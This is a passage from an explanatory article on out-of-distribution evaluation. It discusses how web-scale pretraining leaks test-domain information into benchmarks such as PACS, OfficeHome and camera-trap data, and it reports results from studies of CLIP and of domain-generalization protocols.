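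Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods and ask them for real benchmarks on which these methods succeed. Their candidates include predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, predicting hospital mortality across a change of clinical information system, and the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. Success on the camera-trap pictures would be odd support for the argument about reversals, because OoD-Bench measured a large diversity shift and no correlation shift on four of the camera-trap locations.

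### What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web

All these comparisons assume that the tester knows the training distribution, but nobody fully knows it for models pretrained on huge web datasets. Olawale Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. The assumption is tempting partly because such models do well on test sets that used to count as out of distribution.

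CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, handles sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet do, but its web data already contain many of them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested whether this exposure explained the advantage by sorting LAION, a large web collection, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. When trained on only one kind, CLIP generalized to the other only about as well as ImageNet-trained models do, so most of its apparent robustness had come from exposure. The same may be true of the models trained on extra data in the study by Taori and colleagues, some of which were as much as 29 points above the trend on ImageNet-R.

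A combination such as a cow on a beach is probably not new to a model trained on web-scale data, so diversity shift in the strict sense becomes rare. Correlation shift can still occur. If 95% of the cows in web images stand on grass, a model that has also seen cows on sand can still learn that grass is good evidence for a cow. The errors collected in SpuriVerse suggest that large vision-language models do rely on such associations. In most benchmarks, "out of distribution" means only outside the data used for fine-tuning, so a good score may come from pretraining.

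Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much of a score might come from pretraining. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained either the whole network or only the last layer on the benchmark's training domains. Training only the last layer relies more on the pretrained features. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on the held-out domain, in percent.

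| Test pictures | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | With labels | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | With labels | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| OfficeHome, average of four domains | With labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome, average of four domains | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |

Training the whole network on the benchmark did not improve results on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but greatly improved them on sketches, which do not. The researchers take this as a sign of leakage, meaning that the pretrained network already held information about the test domain. The result on OfficeHome may also have another cause, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can spoil general features that would have helped on any new domain. The link between the size of the gain and similarity to ImageNet favours leakage but does not rule out this other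 explanation.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels, or training from scratch. Pretraining without labels removes information about ImageNet's categories, but the network has still seen the pictures. It also lowers the score from 65.5% to 57.3%. With the label-free pretraining in the table, training the whole network was again the better choice. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also suggest judging each trained model on several test domains, so that a tester can't tune it to one of them. On one group of domains in the dataset NICO++, this cut the advantage of choosing settings on test data from 1.26 to 0.72 points.

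Training from scratch is the cleanest way to restore a known training distribution, and for Colored MNIST it takes very little compute. It is less practical for photographs. PACS has only 9,991 pictures, too few to train a large network well. A model trained from scratch also differs from the pretrained one that people will use, because pretraining changes which features are easy to learn. A small network trained from scratch may rely on the background when a large pretrained one does not, or the reverse.

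Newly sampled test data solve the narrower problem of memorization. A model can't have memorized pictures or sentences that a program made after its training ended, but they may still be the same kind of example it was trained on. A new picture of a corgi in the snow can repeat a combination of animal and background from the training data, and an image generator that learned from the web will reproduce many of the web's associations. The problem is clearer for tabular models that learn from random causal models. If a new table comes from a generator like the one used in training, the model has seen none of its rows, but it is the same kind of table on which AVICI scored 97.8.
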